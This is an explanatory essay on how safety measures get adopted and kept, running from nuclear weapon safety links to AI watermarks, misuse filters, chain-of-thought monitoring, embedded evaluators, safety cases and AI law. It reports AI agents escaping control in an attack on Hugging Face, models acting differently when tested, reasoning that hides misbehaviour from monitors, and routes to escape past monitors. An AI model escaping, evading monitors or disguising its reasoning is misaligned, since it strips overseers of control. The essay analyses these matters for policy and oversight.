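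The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains why there are two strong links. Tests gave engineers confidence that each would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

A very hot fire could destroy both strong links at once, so the design also has a weak link, a part the weapon can't work without, such as a capacitor. The weak link is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before it destroys them.

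### The campaign to refit old bombs

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons remained. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required the system in every new design and asked his superiors to press for refits.

Sandia's management was reluctant to ask for refits. Some managers said that doing so would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been faulty, and that new weapons would soon replace the old ones anyway. In 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the safety concerns in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission and recommended refitting or retiring many of the weapons. Peurifoy said the letter caused "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer claim they hadn't known.

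Starting in 1975, his colleague Stan Spray showed officers and officials circuit boards he had burned in tests, to demonstrate how heat could turn an insulator into a conductor. Audiences were usually receptive, but little changed. In September 1980 a bomber carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

Two more reviews, in 1985 and 1988, supported the engineers. The 1985 group found it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984, although the technical means had been known since 1973. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, who raised it with Defence Secretary Dick Cheney. The *Washington Post* published a series of articles in spring 1990, and in June Cheney removed the SRAM-A, the short-range missile that worried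 the engineers most, from the bombers on alert. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) counts more than 5,000 people briefed, two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé before the last of the weapons Peurifoy thought unsafe were gone.

### What the Drell panel found

The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the whole stockpile. In December 1990, 18 years after Sandia developed the strong and weak links, the physicists reported that 52% of the weapons had them. They called the system "relatively simple and inexpensive" and saw no technical reason for delay.

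Their report suggests several other reasons. Money for refits came from a limited budget that gave priority to producing new weapons, whereas Kennedy's locks had received extra funding. Officials also left old weapons unmodified because they expected to replace them, but the replacements came late. The Defense and Energy departments shared responsibility for safety, but Energy's top nuclear weapons post went more than three years without a permanent holder. The service that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, which put officers' career interests in conflict with their findings.

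The panel proposed that independent "red teams" look for faults in each weapon and have direct access to the two departments' secretaries. It also wanted every weapon to have the links, and every bomb and missile carried by aircraft to have explosives that don't go off in a fire or crash.

These insensitive explosives had a larger drawback. They contain only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosives, so a warhead needs more of them and gets heavier. In 1983 designers left them out of the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. In May 1990 Cheney defended the warhead as safe when "properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The panel asked the government to consider a redesign, but the Navy kept the warhead and its original type of explosive.

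Cost was a serious objection to some upgrades. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group critical of the weapons laboratories, argues that upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending, partly because almost nobody is known to have been hurt by a nuclear weapon in an accident. But the record of past injuries is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident that could destroy a city, and it doesn't justify leaving out a cheap device. Retiring a dangerous weapon could also be cheaper than refitting it, and the end of the Cold War made retirement much easier.

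### The watermark OpenAI withheld

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark makes the pick depend on a secret key. In a design that Scott Aaronson described in 2022, while working at OpenAI, a program uses the key and the last few words to give every candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1. It picks the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability. Each word still comes up with its original probability, so readers don't notice the watermark.

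Anyone with the key can recompute *r* for each word in a text and add up −ln(1 − *r*). Unmarked text averages 1 per word. If the model always had two equally likely words to choose from, marked text would average 1.5. A marked 100-word passage would then score about 150 instead of 100, while chance typically moves an unmarked score by only about 10. The mark is much fainter where the model has little choice, as in a list of dates.

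In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had not released a watermark for ChatGPT's text that had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. But in a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. OpenAI also said that people could remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

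These are real weaknesses, but the survey also shows a commercial problem. Watermarking would mostly benefit teachers and readers, while OpenAI would lose customers. Google did add a text watermark to its Gemini models, and it reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked text about equally in a test on about 20 million responses. The loss of quality was therefore small, and a company less worried about losing users could accept it.

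Some jurisdictions have since made marking AI-generated content a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't require a watermark specifically. The requirement took effect in August 2026 for new systems, with extra time for those already on the market, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text.

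A law that requires every company to watermark its output removes much of the problem OpenAI's survey found, because users can't avoid the watermark by switching to another company that obeys the law. But they can still run an open model on their own computer and turn the watermark off.

### The filters companies adopted

Filters against biological misuse did much better. These filters are separate models that read requests and answers and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its filter cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, while blocking an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raising running costs by 23.7%.

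That is more than twice the running cost of the hypothetical monitor, yet Anthropic began using filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By January 2026 its researchers had a cheaper version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

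The filters had advantages that the watermark lacked. Companies had already promised safeguards in their frontier safety frameworks, so someone was responsible for providing them. Few customers wanted the blocked answers, and a company whose model helped with an attack could expect much of the blame. The filters still hinder biologists with legitimate questions. They also work only on models that a company runs itself, since anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

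### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can have a second model read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Running the second model costs money, but the first model already produces the text it reads.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if developers don't train the model against the monitor. If a developer penalises reasoning that looks suspicious, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. The monitor would then flag fewer problems, and the developer could mistake this for success. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls the method promising but fragile. Even without such training, a model's written reasoning may omit something that affected its answer.

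Developers already use this kind of monitoring, but keeping it reliable means giving up some improvements a company might want, such as reasoning that looks better to customers or a faster model that does less of its thinking in words. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has given these up without seeing its training records, which an embedded evaluator could check.

### Who pays when companies share a model?

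Many businesses build products on a model that another company trained. A travel agency, for example, might rent one for its customer chatbot. Both companies can make the chatbot safer, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much each will spend on that.

In the model, one provider serves several competing firms. The provider decides how much safety work to do, and each firm then bargains with it over a fee. Next, each firm adds safety work of its own and competes for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the firm bears the cost in fines or lost reputation. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

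*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety work and *k* is the firm's own. The last term is the cost of accidents, scaled by *b*. Because *ρ* is less than 1, the provider's general work gets less useful to a particular firm as it grows. A higher *β* means safety work reduces accidents faster.

Competing firms do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* is 1, so doubling safety work halves the cost of accidents. If the firms still add work of their own, their level of safety under Tsoy's formulas is 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

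That isn't necessarily too much safety. If customers' gains from the products count as well, the best level in this example is 58% above the industry's, slightly more than the firms choose. If the products were more alike, the firms could exceed that level too. Neither calculation includes the harm that accidents do to customers or strangers.

The provider may do too little for the opposite reason. Its work helps every firm at once, but it recovers only part of the gain through fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and gets half the gain from each bargain, and *ρ* is 0.5. While the firms are still adding their own work, the provider does only a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the product is just as safe, but each pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the firms add nothing, the provider's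 shortfall makes the product less safe.

The firms could all gain by paying the provider to do more safety work, but each bargains separately and would rather let the others pay. With many firms, however, the provider can earn enough from safety that it does all the work itself.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and has only one provider. It also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business, which may be wrong in a fast-changing industry.

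### Policies that change who pays

Tsoy compares several policies, assuming that regulators can enforce them perfectly.

| Policy | Who pays at first | Effect on safety work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for finished products | Firms that use the model | Total rises if the standard is above current levels, and the provider does no less | Firms may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the model itself | Provider | Provider does more and firms may do less, but the total doesn't fall | Provider may leave the market |
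| Higher fines for accidents | Firms that use the model | Total rises | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Government | Total rises if the right company gets the money | Government has to find the money |

While firms are adding their own safety work, a subsidy to the firms increases the total amount of safety work, but a subsidy to the provider only shifts work from the firms to the provider without making the product safer. Once the provider does all the safety work, the subsidy has to go to the provider. The government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

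In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one provider and one firm, weak safety rules could reduce safety work. Tsoy's model doesn't produce that result, and Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. So whether a weak rule helps may depend on the market it applies to.

Fines are less useful against catastrophes, a limitation that Tsoy leaves out. A catastrophe can cost more than everything a company owns, and raising the fine above what the company can pay gives it no more reason to be careful. A minimum standard avoids this problem because the company has to pay for the safety work before anything goes wrong.

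## What keeps a safety measure in place once it is adopted?

A developer that adopts a safety measure can usually drop it later. How easily it can do so depends on who can change the rule, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The table is ordered roughly from least to most binding.

| What holds the developer | Who can change it | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
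| Its own safety framework | The company | Mostly the company | Criticism, and possibly a lawsuit for misleading the public |
| White House Accord | The companies and the White House | An auditor the company hires and a board committee | No set penalty |
| Agreement with embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluators | The evaluators | A critical public report |
| California's frontier AI law | The state legislature, but each company writes its own framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
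| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Promises that companies write themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to choose and state the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

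Anthropic's framework includes one such level. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company said in early 2025 that it would add security protections before releasing any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons.

Researchers have scored both companies' safety frameworks and their behaviour. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies leaving out practices that a competitor's framework already included.

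*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at an earlier set of promises, which companies made to President Biden in 2023. Wang and colleagues turned eight promises into a detailed scoring sheet and searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise.

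A zero in that study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it protects its model weights. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. But a promise meant to reassure outsiders fails to do so if they have no evidence that it is being kept.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, and to define level 4 before reaching level 3.

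In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise about level 4. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4, though without the detailed warning tests in the original promise. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but not in the main list of revisions.

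The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when a full rewrite dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The race models partly support him, since one company slowing down removes only part of the danger. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because rivals were close, which is when such a promise matters most.

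Chris Painter of the evaluator METR raised a different worry with *TIME*. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold was a definite event that people could notice. A series of risk reports may describe slowly growing danger without ever reaching a point where anyone has to stop.

Since the promise ended, Anthropic has delayed a major training run without having promised to. With no promise in place, Anthropic alone decided when the delay was long enough.

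### When a rival's lapse releases everyone

OpenAI's framework has had a similar exit clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

The argument for the clause is good when the risk is misuse by customers. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, one company's refusal to give it protects few people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second escaped model adds to the danger from the first.

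The clause also makes every framework that includes it depend on the least careful company. Suppose three developers have such clauses and a fourth releases a model with no safeguards against a certain risk. The other three may then all relax their own safeguards, and each can cite the others as further evidence that competitors have lowered theirs. The conditions OpenAI attached would slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

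### What the White House Accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control:

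- controls during training and deployment that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and repairs faults
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The last layer could matter because it gives directors information that doesn't come only from the chief executive. But the Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The four layers don't require a model to pass any particular test before release. They don't cover developers outside the six companies, and, as Gan notes, they set no limit on speed.

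The Accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December the companies' representatives met officials at the White House and accepted dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

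In December 2026 it was therefore too early to judge whether the companies had complied. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering turning the Accord into binding regulation. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has 120 days from 4 October, or until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

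### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Some dangers depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every place where its staff use the model.

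An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine unfinished models, read monitoring records and question the engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only frontier developers that had let in such evaluators by early December 2026.

Anthropic began with a team from METR. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explains that much of the evidence about Anthropic's models is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ a good deal from Apollo's at OpenAI.

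| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside | Six | Six |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Managers encourage staff to cooperate | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
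| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |

The details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

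METR and Apollo Research can both tell the public when a company has cut something important. METR can dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

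METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, where OpenAI has given it more freedom to set its own priorities. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement refers to the Accord, a weaker commitment, but not to the pledge. The pilot could still lead to broader access, but Apollo's part lasts only four months, and nothing obliges OpenAI to renew it.

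Anthropic gives most other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors miss things even though they have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase while traders in one of its offices built up losses of more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had withheld information from its regulator. A six-person AI evaluation team that can't demand documents has a harder job. It also can't stop a training run or a release, so it has influence only if someone else acts on its report.

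### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

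AI auditing has neither safeguard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, though her firm sells such services and would gain from accreditation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also concedes, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

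METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants, according to Tom's Hardware. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to give it access, and a company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time. A regulator could fix this by assigning evaluators to companies, paying the evaluators from an industry levy, and forbidding companies to dismiss them over their findings.

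### Making the developer prove its case

In a safety case, the developer has to set out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and someone else looks for flaws in it. In an audit, by contrast, auditors usually check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting system is safe.

Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a safety case and can't run a platform until the regulator accepts it.

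*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it from causing one, it can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers say it is safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so developers will have to rely on the others.

Suppose a developer argues that its agents try to escape in at most one run in 1,000, and that its monitor misses at most one attempt in 100. If the two are independent, agents escape in at most one run in 100,000. A reviewer would ask how many runs there will be, because a million runs a year would mean up to ten expected escapes. The reviewer would also question the independence, because an agent might try only when it predicts the monitor will miss the attempt.

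Apollo will test an argument of this type at OpenAI by assessing whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls, whether hard tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases.

Safety cases can turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A safety case therefore needs a reader who can reject it. Gan took the race model's figures from a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Forecasters judged that this would lower the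 chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, with much of the reduction coming from the cap.

### When a court can use the promise

A voluntary promise may have legal force if a company uses it to reassure people. American consumer law forbids businesses to deceive the public, and claiming a safeguard the company doesn't have may count as deception. According to Baker Botts, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

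On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that its agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages.

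Bonta is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to take away its profits from practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

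The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its new frontier AI law. The older laws are broad, but a suit under them comes after the damage and may take years. They could also discourage companies from making safety promises, since breaking one could expose a company to a suit. Laws that require companies to publish their safety plans remove the option of promising nothing.

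### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

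The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

An early dispute over California's SB 53 centered on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had complied. California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under the law.

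New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker law before that version could take effect.

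Illinois requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which California doesn't. With an audit, the state no longer has to rely on a company's own account of whether it followed its framework.

### What the EU can do

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

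The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details, including when a company should bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

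For a developer with yearly sales of €50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation is roughly €1 million, and the same company would take in that much in sales in under 11 minutes. No EU fine against a frontier developer is publicly known, which isn't surprising because the power to impose them began only four months ago.

The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over an experimental model that a developer uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models of that kind.

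### Can Washington override the states?

Companies and the Trump administration would rather have one national rule than 50 state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national policy framework, but Congress hasn't enacted it.

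A national law could improve on state laws, because AI risks cross state borders and a federal agency could hire more experts than a state could. But if Congress blocks state laws without imposing equivalent duties, the Accord would be the main rule left for frontier developers in the United States.

### Should the rules bend?

People who favour flexible promises worry that laws become outdated. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. As algorithms improve, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also misses a growing number of dangerous models. A company can rewrite its safety framework in a week if it discovers a new danger. A rule that requires an outdated test may even do harm by taking up the time of people who could be looking for newer problems.

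These are good reasons to keep the details of a test out of a statute, but weaker reasons to let the company decide whether to test at all. When competition was close, companies mostly used flexibility to weaken their commitments, as with Anthropic's commitment to pause and the computing power OpenAI promised its safety team. Developers have also added safeguards without a law, including the filters against biological misuse, but few customers wanted what those filters blocked. A binding rule is most useful for measures that a company would want to drop when a rival is catching up.

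Binding rules can also be weakened, as the history of the New York act shows, but legislators have to do it in public, and all competitors get the same relief at once.

A law can set the duty and leave the details to someone who can update them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold without a new law, and the code of practice can change faster than the Act. California instead lets companies write the details, which keeps the rules current but rewards vague frameworks. The approach works better if a company can't loosen the rule itself under pressure. A regulator could, for example, let a company strengthen its framework immediately but make it wait 90 days before weakening it.

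### One skipped test

Suppose a developer's framework requires a two-week test of whether a new model can break out of the company's computers. A rival is about to launch, and the managers skip the test because launching two weeks earlier is worth $30 million to them.

Under a voluntary framework, if a company skipped a safety test, outsiders might never learn of it. The company could also say that the test didn't apply. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model, and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both companies faced criticism but kept selling the models.

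The Accord's auditor might notice the gap and tell the board committee, which could order the test. But if the auditor checks controls only once a year, the model might be on sale for months before that happens. The company could also argue that it hadn't violated the Accord, since the Accord doesn't name the test.

An embedded evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic would probably see that the test results were missing and could report this without permission. With Apollo's access at OpenAI, the outcome would depend on whether the test fell within the agreed claims and models. The launch could go ahead in either case.

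In California, the company would break the law by skipping the test, because it has to follow its framework. It would have to omit the result from the model's public report or misstate it, and a safety employee could report the breach with legal protection. Yet the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a thirtieth of what the company gained. The company could also delete the test from its framework on launch day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. New York's larger fine for repeated violations would still be only a tenth of the gain, and an Illinois auditor might find the problem a year late.

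In the EU, the Commission could demand the test results, run the test itself and take the model off the market. A developer with €50 billion in sales would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion to gain about €30 million, so even a 2% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the profit. The Commission would probably impose far less than the maximum for a single skipped test. Losing European customers until the test was done might deter the managers more, because they would lose the weeks they had tried to save.
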